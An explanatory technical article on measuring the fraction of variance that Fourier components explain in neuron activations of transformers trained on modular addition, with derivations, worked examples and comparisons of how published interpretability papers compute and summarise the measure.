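# Fourier components and the fraction of variance they explain in neural network activations

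## What does it mean to describe a neuron by its Fourier components?

A neuron in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. That result is a single number called the neuron's activation. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, so in a trained network only the activations change from one input to the next.

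Fourier analysis represents a signal as a sum of sine and cosine waves. To apply it to a neuron, researchers record the neuron's activation on every input in some set and fit waves to those activations. Each wave in the fit is a Fourier component. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the share of the neuron's variation that a handful of these components can reproduce.

### A network whose every input fits in a table

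Most of this work rests on modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a clock, where p is 12 and five hours after 9am is 2pm. The task is easy to state, but how networks learn it is hard to work out, which is why *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "canonical problem" for controlled studies of learning.

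The best-known example is in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), where p is 113. The inputs a and b each run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network first memorised the training pairs and failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed success is called grokking, and Nanda and colleagues analysed the network's internals to explain it.

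The network is a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the kind of network used in language models. Its input is the sequence "a b =". Each number is given as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in the number's position and 0 everywhere else, so the input doesn't indicate that 6 is close to 7. A learned table, the embedding, converts each symbol to a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then move information about a and b to the position of the equals sign. A layer of 512 neurons processes that information using a fixed function, ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A final set of weights converts the 512 activations to 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

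Because there are so few inputs, a researcher can run the trained network on all of them and record one neuron's activation for each pair in a grid, with a along one side and b along the other. This grid is the neuron's activation table. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, note that any single activation in the network is a function that assigns one real number to each pair, which is equivalent to a list of p² numbers. When each cell is shaded by its value, the shading in their network repeats at regular intervals in both directions. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, combine the same data for a whole layer into one "hidden table" with a row for each of the p² inputs and a column for each neuron. They use this table only for measurement and still train the network only on its training pairs.

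The researcher chooses the order of the rows and columns, and this choice can affect whether waves appear. For modular multiplication, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the components of a transformer's embedding all look noisy when the numbers are in the usual order (0, 1, 2, ...), but several become sine waves when the numbers are sorted by discrete logarithm. A number's discrete logarithm is the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number modulo p. Earlier analyses kept the usual order and missed the pattern. If no waves appear, the rows and columns may just be in the wrong order.

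### Waves on 113 points

It is easiest to start with one input. Hold b fixed, and the neuron's table shrinks to a list of 113 activations, one for each value of a. A cosine wave on the same 113 points has the form

R · cos(2πka/p + φ).

The frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave makes as a runs through its p values. The period p/k is the distance from one peak to the next. For k = 14 and p = 113 it is about 8.07, so the peaks generally don't fall on whole numbers. The amplitude R is the height of the wave, and the phase φ shifts it sideways. Researchers usually fit an unshifted cosine and sine of the same frequency rather than fitting the phase directly, because a weighted sum of the two can produce a wave with any amplitude and phase.

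For real-valued signals such as activations, frequencies above p/2 add nothing new. At a whole number a, the cosine of frequency p−k equals cos(2πa − 2πka/p). The 2πa is a whole number of turns, so it drops out and leaves the cosine of frequency k. The sine of frequency p−k is the sine of frequency k with its sign flipped, which the fit accounts for by changing the sign of the coefficient. With p = 113, frequencies 14 and 99 are therefore equivalent, and there are 56 distinct frequencies.

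The 56 cosines, 56 sines and one constant make 113 waves, the same as the number of entries in the list. They are mutually orthogonal (multiplying any two different waves point by point and adding the results gives zero), so they work as a set of coordinates, and any list of 113 numbers is exactly a weighted sum of them. For two inputs, a and b, there are 12,769 products of one wave in a with one wave in b. These products are also mutually orthogonal, and any 113 × 113 grid of numbers is exactly a weighted sum of them.

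It follows that having Fourier components is no distinction. Every neuron has them, including one with random activations. The informative case is a neuron that needs only a few. Nanda and Lieberum write out the first neuron in their network as an example. With w = 2π·42/113, its activation is approximately

109 − 39(cos wa + cos wb) − 76(sin wa + sin wb) + 36(cos wa sin wb + sin wa cos wb) − 10 cos wa cos wb + 38 sin wa sin wb.

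Describing a neuron by its Fourier components here means replacing 12,769 entries with six coefficients and one frequency. The quality of the description depends on what it leaves out.

### Variance, and the share of it that waves explain

Variance measures how much a set of numbers spreads around its average. It is the average of the squared differences between each number and that average. A neuron with the same activation on every input has variance zero. A pure wave of amplitude 10 on the 113 points has variance 50, whatever its frequency or phase. The constant 109 in the formula above adds nothing to the variance, because it shifts every activation by the same amount.

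The fraction of variance explained is 1 − (residual variance / original variance), where the residual is what remains of the activation table after subtracting the fitted waves. For example, if a neuron's activations have variance 200 and the residual has variance 20, the waves explain 0.9, or 90%, of the variance. A value of 1 means the waves reproduce the neuron's variation perfectly, and 0 means they do no better than its average. The formula for the neuron described earlier explains more than 90% of that neuron's variance.

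### Why anyone looks for waves

We fit waves, rather than straight lines or other curves, because one method for modular addition is naturally built from waves. Nanda and colleagues found this method in their trained transformer and named it Fourier multiplication; later authors mostly call it the clock algorithm. For a fixed frequency k, let w = 2πk/p.

1. Turn each input into an angle, wa for a and wb for b. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine.
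2. Add the angles. This takes the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c equals a+b up to a multiple of p.

The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because adding a full turn to an angle leaves its sine and cosine unchanged. The third step also takes little computation. The score equals cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc), which for any given c is a weighted sum of two numbers the network has already computed, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)).

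Step 2 is harder because it requires products, and a network's weights can only scale and add. The products must come from the attention heads or from the bend in the ReLU function. In Nanda and Lieberum's example of the ReLU case, a neuron whose weighted sum is 0.5 + cos wa + cos wb has an activation after ReLU close to 0.71 + 0.695 cos wa + 0.695 cos wb + 0.43 cos wa cos wb. The last term is one of the products in the identities, which is why product waves appear in the activation tables of individual neurons.

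A single frequency would be enough if the network could compare scores with perfect precision, but the right answer wins by only a tiny margin. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds up the scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At an error of 8, the wave with k = 35 is at −0.990, which offsets the high score from k = 14. At an error of 16, both of these waves are high (0.994 for k = 14 and 0.961 for k = 35), but the wave with k = 52 is well below zero. Only the right answer is at a peak of all five waves. The few frequencies that the network computes with are called its key frequencies.

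If a network works this way, its embedding, neurons and logits should all contain waves at the same few frequencies. Researchers usually test this prediction with FVE. Later work has supported this account. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) still describe the learned method as placing each operand on a circle at a few frequencies and adding the angles, and they found it under every training method they tried that led to grokking.

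We can also expect waves for a more abstract reason. The one-hot vector for a is a function on the p positions, with the value 1 at a and 0 elsewhere, and the same holds for b. The convolution of these two functions at position t is the sum, over all s, of the first function's value at t−s times the second's value at s, with positions wrapping around at p. A term is nonzero only when s = b and t−s = a, so the result is the one-hot vector for a+b modulo p. Modular addition of one-hot inputs is therefore a convolution. Fourier waves diagonalise convolutions, which means that the frequency-k component of the result depends only on the frequency-k components of the two inputs, and one multiplication per frequency replaces the whole sum.

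This shows that waves are convenient, but not that training will find them. Ordinary addition, without the remainder, is also a convolution, and a network might do it just as well by learning how large each number is and adding the sizes. For modular addition, Edelman and colleagues proved a stronger result about a simplified network with one hidden layer and squaring in place of ReLU. If such a network has at least 4(p−1) neurons and separates right answers from wrong ones by the widest margin possible for its total weight, then the weights of every neuron form pure waves of a single frequency.

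### What people infer from a high value

A high FVE does not by itself show that the pattern is more than chance, that the network runs a particular algorithm, or that the network uses the component to produce its answers, though researchers commonly infer all three.

Ruling out chance requires an estimate of what chance would produce. Nanda and Lieberum took the sparse spectrum of their embedding as "very strong evidence" that the network works with waves, because they would otherwise have expected a roughly uniform spread over frequencies. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) uses a similar baseline, counting a frequency as present when it captures more than twice the variance it would have under an even spread.

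Identifying a network's algorithm takes more evidence than finding waves in its neurons, because the clock algorithm and at least one rival, the pizza algorithm, start from the same sines and cosines. In addition to examining the input frequencies, Sager and colleagues therefore fitted a trigonometric function to the logits and compared runs before concluding that their networks shared one computation.

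A wave can be prominent in a neuron's table even if later layers don't use it. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan warn that even a high share of variance in waves of a+b, the quantity the model must compute, does not by itself imply that the features support correct predictions. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's internal signal and measuring how the output changes. They either set the signal to zero or replace it with its average over some set of inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value to the network, which is the reason for using the average. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes such an experiment on models trained on modular arithmetic. The models could still solve the task after the researchers discarded everything in a layer's activations except the mean and five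 selected Fourier components.

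## How is the fraction of variance explained computed?

The simplest case is a neuron with one input variable, n, which takes whole-number values from 0 to p−1. Let x(n) be the neuron's activation on input n.

1. Run the network on every input to fill the activation table: x(0), x(1), ..., x(p−1).
2. Subtract the average of the list from every entry. Call the centred values y(n).
3. Build a cosine and a sine for each frequency k from 1 up to p/2: √(2/p) · cos(2πkn/p) and √(2/p) · sin(2πkn/p). The factor √(2/p) makes the squares of each wave's values add up to 1. Orthogonal waves scaled in this way form an orthonormal basis.
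4. Project y onto each wave, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is the wave's coefficient.
5. Square every coefficient.
6. For each frequency, add the squared cosine coefficient and the squared sine coefficient. The sum is the energy of that frequency.
7. Divide each energy by the total, which is the sum of the squares of y(n).

Step 7 gives each frequency's share of the variance, and the FVE of a set of frequencies is the sum of their shares. If p is even, the frequency p/2 has only one wave, the cosine, because its sine is zero at every whole number. The cosine alternates between 1 and −1, so its factor is √(1/p).

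Step 6 makes the result independent of phase, because shifting a wave sideways changes its cosine and sine coefficients but not the sum of their squares.

Most software has a fast Fourier transform, which replaces steps 3 and 4. It returns one complex number per frequency, and the energy is 2/p times that number's squared magnitude (1/p times for the frequency p/2). Sager and colleagues compute the Fourier power of a neuron's weights from such squared magnitudes. Nanda and colleagues instead wrote out the waves explicitly and projected onto them, according to *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of notes on their paper and code. Both methods give the same shares.

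### An example with eight inputs

If p = 8 and x(n) = 3 + 2cos(2πn/8) + sin(2π·3n/8), the eight activations are 5, 5.12, 2, 2.29, 1, 0.88, 4 and 3.71 to two decimals. Their average is 3, and subtracting it leaves 2, 2.12, −1, −0.71, −2, −2.12, 1 and 0.71. The squares of these add up to 20, so the variance is 20/8 = 2.5.

The scaling factor is √(2/8) = 0.5. Projecting onto the cosine of frequency 1 gives a coefficient of 4, projecting onto the sine of frequency 3 gives 2, and every other coefficient is zero. The energies are the squared coefficients, 16 and 4, so frequency 1 explains 16/20 = 80% of the variance and frequency 3 explains 20%.

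The squaring matters when comparing published numbers. The unsquared coefficients, 4 and 2, would give a split of 67% to 33%. Papers sometimes report norms, which are square roots of energies and make small components look larger than they are on the variance scale. For example, Nanda and colleagues approximated the weights from the neurons to the logits with waves at five frequencies, and the error's norm was under 0.55% of the original, or about 0.003% when squared.

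### Why the shares add up to 100%

The shares in the example add up to 100%, and they do so for any activation table. This is Parseval's identity. Call the orthonormal waves u₁, u₂, and so on, and let c_j be the coefficient of y on wave u_j. Since the waves form a complete set of coordinates, y is exactly the sum of all the c_j·u_j. Squaring this sum and adding over the inputs produces one term for every pair of waves:

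Σ y(n)² = Σ over i and j of c_i · c_j · (Σ u_i(n)·u_j(n)).

The inner sum is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so all the mixed terms vanish:

Σ y(n)² = Σ c_j².

The left side is the total from step 7 and the right side is the sum of all the energies, so the energies account for all the variance without counting any of it twice.

The same argument shows that a frequency's share is an R², the usual measure of how well a regression fits. Suppose we fit only some of the waves, a set S, with adjustable coefficients b_j. By Parseval's identity the squared error is

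Σ over S of (c_j − b_j)² + Σ outside S of c_j².

The b_j appear only in the first sum, which is smallest when every b_j equals c_j. Least squares therefore gives the projections from step 4, and its error equals the energy of the waves left out. Dividing that error by the total and subtracting the result from 1 gives R², which equals the sum of the shares of the waves in S.

It also follows that a wave's coefficient doesn't depend on which other waves are in the fit. If a researcher adds a sixth frequency to a fit with five, the shares of variance explained by the first five don't change. Ordinary regressions rarely have this property, and here it depends on having data for every input.

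Changing the order of the inputs moves energy between frequencies, but the shares still add up to 100%. *The Discrete-Log Clock* sorts the inputs by discrete logarithm and classifies 96.9% of the neurons in its modular multiplication network as cleanly tuned to a single frequency.

### What happens if the mean stays in

If we skip step 2 in the example, the constant 3 counts as a component. It adds 3² = 9 to the average square, while frequency 1 adds 2 and frequency 3 adds 0.5, so the total is 11.5 instead of 2.5. The constant and frequency 1 together then "explain" 11/11.5 = 95.7% of the total, although frequency 1 still accounts for only 80% of the activation's variance across inputs.

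A larger constant makes this worse. With 30 in place of 3, the same two components reach 99.9%, although the waves are unchanged. This matters in practice for ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative and so have a positive average unless the neuron is always at zero. If a neuron's activation on each input is a random number between 0 and 1, the average square is about 1/3 and the squared average is about 1/4, so a constant alone would account for about 75% of the uncentred total. A neuron with no substantial wave can therefore have an uncentred value of 80%.

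Leaving the mean in can also lower the result, depending on how the code groups the components. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) includes working code for a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The code groups the components of each frequency into a block that also includes the constant, then divides the largest block by the sum of all 55 blocks. If the constant were large, it would be counted once in the numerator and 55 times in the denominator, and every neuron's value would approach 1/55, or about 2%. Balcells avoids this by first subtracting each neuron's mean, which makes the constant zero.

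Formal definitions include the centring. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan divide by the centred energy of the activations. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, also uses centred energy in a "Fourier-energy fraction" for a network with a single neuron. Both definitions subtract each neuron's average over the inputs. Subtracting the average over the neurons on each input, as some normalisation layers do, doesn't remove the constant.

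### Free fits, fixed fits and held-out scores

Papers use "fraction of variance explained" for at least three quantities. They differ in what the researcher fits to the data and which data the researcher uses to compute the score.

A free fit chooses a cosine coefficient and a sine coefficient for each frequency to match the activations. The seven steps compute the fraction of variance that this kind of fit explains. Nanda and colleagues give a one-input example from the attention heads of their transformer. In each head, a score determines how much attention the number a receives, with one score for each of the 113 possible values of a. They fitted one cosine and one sine of a single frequency to each head's 113 scores. With only two coefficients each, the fits explained 99.0%, 95.2%, 99.1% and 92.4% of the variance in the four heads.

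In a fixed fit, the researcher chooses the exact wave beforehand, including its phase, and adjusts only its amplitude, which makes it a stricter test than a free fit. If a signal is a pure wave whose phase differs from the expected one by an angle δ, the free fit explains 100% of its variance and the fixed fit explains a fraction cos²δ. The fixed fit therefore explains about 97% of the variance when the phase is off by 10 degrees, 50% at 45 degrees, and none at 90 degrees. In the eight-input example, a free fit at frequency 1 explains 80% of the variance, while a fixed fit of sin(2πn/8) explains 0%.

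Fixed fits are useful when a theory predicts the phase. The clock algorithm needs cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at each key frequency, and Nanda and colleagues used the weights to find ten weighted sums of neurons that should carry these waves. They fitted each sum with a single multiple of its predicted wave, which explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the sum's variance. For one of the waves of frequency 14, the coefficients of cos wa cos wb and sin wa sin wb were 44.6 and −43.6 when fitted separately. The predicted wave requires them to be equal and opposite, so the fixed fit gives 44.1 and −44.1. They fitted the logits in the same way, and five adjustable amplitudes explained 95% of the variance across all 113³ (about 1.4 million) logits.

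A held-out score takes the coefficients from one set of inputs and measures the error on another:

1 − (squared error on the new inputs) / (squared deviation of the new inputs from their mean).

In the free and fixed fits above, the value can't fall below zero, because least squares can always set the coefficients to zero and predict the mean. Here it can. A wave with the right frequency and phase but c times the right amplitude scores 1 − (1−c)², which is negative once c exceeds 2. A negative score means that the average predicts the new activations better than the waves do. The choice of average also matters a little, because using the average over the old inputs in the denominator can only make the denominator, and therefore the score, larger.

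Sager and colleagues did something close to this with the logits of their networks, but measured accuracy instead. They fitted a trigonometric function on the training pairs alone, and in every run its highest value was at the correct answer for every held-out pair. When they fitted the same kind of function to the full set of logits, it explained only 57% of the variance under standard training and 42% under a modified training rule. Held-out accuracy and held-out FVE are not interchangeable, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest value.

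### When some inputs are missing

Parseval's identity depends on the waves being orthogonal, and they are orthogonal only over the complete set of inputs. The product of two cosines with different frequencies j and k is half the sum of two cosines with frequencies j−k and j+k. Over the full set of p inputs, each of these completes a whole number of cycles, so its values sum to zero. If we drop some of the inputs, the sum is usually not zero.

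Suppose we record the activation in the eight-input example only for n = 0, 2, 4 and 6. The four values are 5, 2, 1 and 4, with an average of 3. On these inputs, the cosine of frequency 3 has the same values as the cosine of frequency 1, and the sine of frequency 3 is the sine of frequency 1 with its sign flipped. The two frequencies therefore fit these values equally well, and each explains 100% of the variance when fitted alone. Their shares add up to 200%, while the true shares over all eight inputs are 80% and 20%.

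If we instead fit one frequency first and assign the remaining variance to the other, the result depends on the order. Frequency 1 gets 100% if we fit it first and 0% if we fit it second.

Both fits looked perfect on the data used to produce them, but their scores differ on the four missing inputs, n = 1, 3, 5 and 7. The fit with frequency 1, which is 3 + 2cos(2πn/8) − sin(2πn/8), has a held-out score of 0.20. The fit with frequency 3 scores −2.2.

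Sampling inputs at random causes less trouble than taking every second one. With 34 inputs drawn at random from 113, the correlation between two different waves is typically about 0.14 instead of zero. But there are 112 waves, so these small correlations add up, and 33 waves plus a constant can generally match any 34 activations exactly. The waves also no longer average to zero over the sample, so the constant overlaps with them and has to be fitted together with them.

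In general, if two waves u and v have length one on the sampled inputs and the fit is αu + βv, its energy is

α² + β² + 2αβ · (Σ u(n)·v(n)).

The last term belongs to both waves, and there is no neutral way to divide it. Fitting one wave first credits it with everything the two have in common. A researcher with partial data can still fit all the chosen waves together and report one R² for the whole set, which doesn't depend on the order, but any division of that R² among the individual waves is arbitrary.

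Orthogonality is also lost, even with no missing inputs, when the fitted functions overlap by construction or when a wave's period doesn't divide the range of inputs, as is common with numbers in text. Sager and colleagues fitted functions for the clock algorithm and its rival, the pizza algorithm, to artificial logits that follow the pizza formula exactly. The clock functions still explained 81% of the variance. Adding the pizza functions raised this by only 19 percentage points, although they would have explained all of the variance if they had been fitted first.

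For a network trained on modular addition, the activation table can include every input pair, regardless of how many were used in training.

### From one neuron to a layer

A layer has hundreds of neurons, each with its own FVE, and papers usually condense these values into one number. The mean FVE is the average of the neurons' values. The pooled FVE is the sum of the neurons' explained variances divided by the sum of their total variances. Papers can also report the share of neurons whose FVE is above a threshold.

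These summaries can differ widely. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one with variance 100 and an FVE of 0.2, the other with variance 1 and an FVE of 1.0. The mean FVE is (0.2 + 1.0)/2 = 0.60. The explained variances are 20 and 1, so the pooled FVE is 21/101 = 0.21. The share of neurons that pass a threshold of 0.85 is one half. All three are correct, but a reader who sees only "the waves explain 60% of the variance" would probably not guess that the waves leave nearly four fifths of the layer's total variance unexplained.

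Pooling weights each neuron by its variance. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that their Fourier fraction, a pooled FVE for waves of a+b, weights neurons by amplitude in this way. They add that the value can rise because the waves grow or because everything else shrinks. The second reason is easy to overlook when FVE rises during training, but plotting the explained and unexplained variance separately would show which one caused the rise.

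The threshold summary is common because it is simple to state. Nanda and colleagues reported that 433 of the 512 neurons in their transformer had over 85% of their variance explained by a single frequency. This count doesn't show how far above 85% those neurons are, or how far below it the other 79 fall. But it can be robust to the choice of cut-off. Balcells, whose code also uses 85% and finds 433 neurons, puts the well-tuned ones between 93% and 100%, so a cut-off of 90% would have given about the same count.

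It is harder to establish whether the two calculations agree in detail. The code behind Nanda and colleagues' plot of this result is missing from their release, according to *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*. Balcells's code divides by the variance in 440 of the 12,768 components other than the constant, rather than by the total variance. With two inputs, most components are products of a wave in a and a wave in b with different frequencies, and the code leaves all of these out. It also omits frequency 56, the highest. A neuron with 90% of its variance at one frequency and 10% in products of different frequencies would therefore score 100%. If a neuron's strongest frequency is among the 55 included, its score is never lower than the FVE computed with the total variance.

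The FVE also depends on whether all neurons must share the same frequencies. Suppose a layer has five groups of neurons with equal total variance, and each group follows a different frequency perfectly. If each neuron may use its own best frequency, the mean FVE is 100%. If we first add up the energies over the layer, no frequency explains more than 20%. Sager and colleagues computed both kinds of summary for the incoming weights of a layer and found that the two can move in opposite directions. When they modified training so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the average share of a neuron's weight power at its strongest frequency rose from 0.667 to 0.884. But the layer as a whole relied on more frequencies, since keeping only the six strongest gave a test accuracy of 69%, compared with 86% under standard training.

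### Rotating the axes

On any one input, the activations of a layer with M neurons are the coordinates of a point in M-dimensional space. We can rotate the axes so that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) begin their analysis of a layer this way in *The Local Interaction Basis*, because single neurons often don't correspond to single features of the computation. They centre the activations, rotate the axes to the principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) and drop the directions with almost no variance.

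Rotating the axes doesn't change the pooled FVE, as long as every neuron is fitted with the same set of waves. The total variance is the average squared distance of the points from their centre, and rotation doesn't change distances. The fitted waves also define points, which rotate with the data, so the numerator and denominator both stay the same.

Unlike the pooled value, per-neuron values can change when the activations are rotated. Suppose the activations of the earlier pair, with variances 100 and 1, are uncorrelated in both the fitted waves and the residuals. After a 45-degree rotation, each new coordinate has variance 50.5, of which the waves explain 10.5, so both have an FVE of 0.21. The mean FVE drops from 0.60 to 0.21 and the share above 0.85 drops from one half to zero, while the pooled value stays at 0.21.

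The pooled value can change under rotation if each neuron uses its own best frequency. Suppose two neurons have equal variance, and one is a pure wave of frequency 1 while the other is a pure wave of frequency 3. The pooled value is 100%. After a 45-degree rotation, each wave contributes half of each coordinate's variance, so the best single frequency for each coordinate explains 50%.

The original axes are special for neurons because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it is a real finding about a network that its individual neurons are nearly pure. Embeddings have no such step, so their per-coordinate FVE depends on axes that may be arbitrary. Stretching the axes, unlike rotating them, can change the pooled FVE. Bushnaq and colleagues rescale their principal components to equal variance, and doing this to the uncorrelated pair would change the pooled FVE from 0.21 to 0.60, since the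 small neuron would then count as much as the large one. Variance is also a poor guide to which neurons later layers use. Sager and colleagues classed about 84 of 256 neurons as nearly unused, based on the size of their outgoing weights.

### Silent neurons

Some ReLU neurons have a weighted sum that is never positive, so their activation is zero on every input. Their variance is also zero, which makes their FVE 0/0 and therefore undefined. Memana's fraction and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's both explicitly require the centred energy to be nonzero. A pooled FVE fails this condition only if every neuron in the layer is constant, because a neuron that is always zero adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator.

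For the other summaries, the researcher has to decide whether to leave out silent neurons or count their FVE as zero, and the choice can change the results considerably. Suppose 112 of 512 neurons are silent and the remaining 400 each have an FVE of 0.9. Leaving out the silent neurons gives a mean FVE of 0.90, with 100% of neurons above 0.85. Counting them as zero gives a mean of 0.70, with 78% above 0.85.

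Code that doesn't explicitly handle neurons with constant activations may give odd results. In Balcells's program, a silent neuron would produce "not a number". Since this value is not less than 0.85, the neuron would escape the filter for poorly explained neurons, and the program would list it as tuned to frequency 1. That evidently didn't happen in the published run, where the only frequencies listed are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A neuron stuck at a constant other than zero is harder to catch, because centring can leave tiny rounding errors instead of exact zeros, and the formula then returns an ordinary-looking FVE for those errors. Excluding neurons whose variance is below a set minimum avoids both problems.

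## Which components should count when a neuron depends on two inputs?

With one input, each frequency has two waves, a cosine and a sine, and its share of the variance is what those two explain together. With two inputs, "frequency k" can refer to waves in a, waves in b, products of the two, or waves in a+b. In an example worked out below, one frequency explains 96% of a simple neuron's variance if all of these count, but 11% if only waves in a+b do.

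### Eight terms for each frequency

The basis for the grid consists of products of one wave in a and one wave in b. They are orthogonal because sums over the grid factorise. If we multiply u_i(a)·u_j(b) by u_m(a)·u_n(b) and add over all pairs, we get

(Σ u_i(a)·u_m(a)) · (Σ u_j(b)·u_n(b)),

which is zero unless i = m and j = n. Parseval's identity therefore holds for the grid just as it does for a list, and we can compute shares of variance in the same way.

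Now fix a frequency k and let w = 2πk/p. Each input contributes a constant, a cosine and a sine, which makes nine products. One of them is the constant 1. The other eight are:

- cos wa and sin wa, which depend on a alone
- cos wb and sin wb, which depend on b alone
- cos wa cos wb, cos wa sin wb, sin wa cos wb and sin wa sin wb, which depend on both.

Balcells arranges the eight terms for each frequency in a 3 × 3 block with the constant in one corner. With p = 113, the 56 frequencies have 448 such terms in total, out of 12,768 non-constant terms in the basis. The other 12,320 are products of two different frequencies, such as a cosine of frequency 14 in a times a sine of frequency 35 in b, so they don't belong to any one frequency.

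Squared coefficients in this basis can't be compared directly, because a wave in one input with coefficient R has variance R²/2, while a product of two waves with coefficient R has variance R²/4. For example, the neuron that Nanda and Lieberum wrote out has single-input terms with coefficients −39 and −76 for each input, and products with coefficients 36, 36, −10 and 38. The products carry 12% of the fit's variance, but using the squared coefficients alone would give 22%.

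It is also not always clear which terms a paper counts. Nanda and colleagues describe their neuron fits as degree-2 polynomials in sines and cosines of one frequency. Taken literally, this description includes cos² wa, which equals ½ + ½cos 2wa and so adds a wave of frequency 2k. But when they keep only the key frequencies in the logits, they count 40 components for five frequencies. Eight per frequency leaves out the squares, so they are probably not in the neuron fits either.

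### Sum and difference components

The four products are convenient for building a basis, but the clock algorithm needs waves in a+b. The clock algorithm's two identities for a+b, together with their counterparts for a−b, convert one into the other:

- cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
- sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
- cos w(a−b) = cos wa cos wb + sin wa sin wb
- sin w(a−b) = sin wa cos wb − cos wa sin wb.

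The two waves in a+b are the sum components at frequency k, and the two waves in a−b are the difference components. All four are orthogonal, and together they can reproduce exactly the same patterns as the four products, so replacing the products with these waves doesn't change the total share of variance the eight terms explain.

The split within that total changes. If the coefficients of cos wa cos wb and sin wa sin wb are A and B, the coefficient of cos w(a+b) is (A−B)/2 and that of cos w(a−b) is (A+B)/2. A single product such as cos wa cos wb is therefore half sum and half difference. The result is a pure sum component only when A = −B.

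Nanda and colleagues, for example, report 60.5 cos wa cos wb − 65.5 sin wa sin wb at frequency 52 for one direction in their neuron layer. This equals 63.0 cos w(a+b) − 2.5 cos w(a−b), so the difference wave has less than 0.2% of the variance of the sum wave. Their fit with the sum wave alone leaves 2.6% of the variance in that direction unexplained, and this difference wave can account for very little of that.

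The products in Nanda and Lieberum's neuron can be rewritten as −24 cos w(a+b) + 36 sin w(a+b) + 14 cos w(a−b). The waves in a or b alone account for 87.6% of the fit's variance, the sum components for 11.2% and the difference component for 1.2%. So even in a network that computes a+b, the sum components can account for only a small share of a neuron's fitted variance.

The software can affect which description a researcher uses. A standard two-dimensional Fourier routine works with complex waves of the form exp(2πi(ra + sb)/p). The entry at r = s = k already belongs to the sum component, and the entry at r = k, s = −k to the difference component. Nanda and colleagues' code builds its waves by multiplying one-dimensional ones, as *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* notes, so it starts from the four products instead. Balcells's code does the same, then recombines the products when it needs waves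 in a+b. This choice follows Nanda's, because the companion notebook, *Frequency-Domain Analysis and Fourier Transforms*, takes almost all its helper functions from teaching materials Nanda wrote for a course called ARENA.

### One neuron worked through

The figures below are calculated, not measured, for an idealised neuron with activation ReLU(cos wa + cos wb). The two inputs have equal amplitudes, the bias (a constant added before the ReLU) is zero, and p is large enough to treat the angles wa and wb as spread evenly around the circle. Trained neurons can come close to this basic form. He and colleagues found that after training, each neuron's weights in their network form a cosine at a single frequency.

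Let z = cos wa + cos wb. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the neuron's output includes the linear term z/2 = ½cos wa + ½cos wb.

For the other half, use the identity z = 2 cos(w(a+b)/2) · cos(w(a−b)/2), which gives

|z|/2 = |cos(w(a+b)/2)| · |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.

Each factor has a standard Fourier series:

|cos(θ/2)| = (2/π) · (1 + (2/3)cos θ − (2/15)cos 2θ + ...).

Multiplying the series for θ = w(a+b) by the series for θ = w(a−b) gives every remaining component. The constant term is 4/π², or 0.405. The coefficients of cos w(a+b) and cos w(a−b) are both (4/π²)·(2/3), or 0.270.

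The total variance is the average of ReLU(z)² minus the square of the average of ReLU(z). The average of z² is 1, because each cosine contributes ½ and the cross term averages to zero. Shifting both angles by half a turn changes z to −z, so each value is as common as its negative, and the average of ReLU(z)² is half the average of z². The variance is therefore ½ − (4/π²)² ≈ 0.336. A wave with amplitude R contributes R²/2 to this variance.

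| Components | Amplitude of each | Share of the neuron's variance |
|---|---|---|
| cos wa and cos wb | 0.500 | 74.5% |
| cos w(a+b) | 0.270 | 10.9% |
| cos w(a−b) | 0.270 | 10.9% |
| cos 2wa and cos 2wb | 0.090 | 2.4% |
| cos 2w(a+b) and cos 2w(a−b) | −0.054 | 0.9% |
| Everything else | | 0.5% |

The eight terms at frequency k explain 96.2% of the variance in total (the rounded shares add up to slightly more). Counting only the waves in a alone or b alone gives 74.5%, and counting only the sum component gives 10.9%. Including cos² wa and cos² wb, as a literal degree-2 polynomial does, would raise the total to 98.6%.

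The neuron's input contains only frequency k, but its activation also contains frequency 2k. The bend in the ReLU introduces the product of cos w(a+b) and cos w(a−b), which equals ½cos 2wa + ½cos 2wb. These two waves explain 2.4% of the variance, and all eight terms at 2k explain 3.3%. The doubled frequency is only a by-product in this neuron, though later layers may use it.

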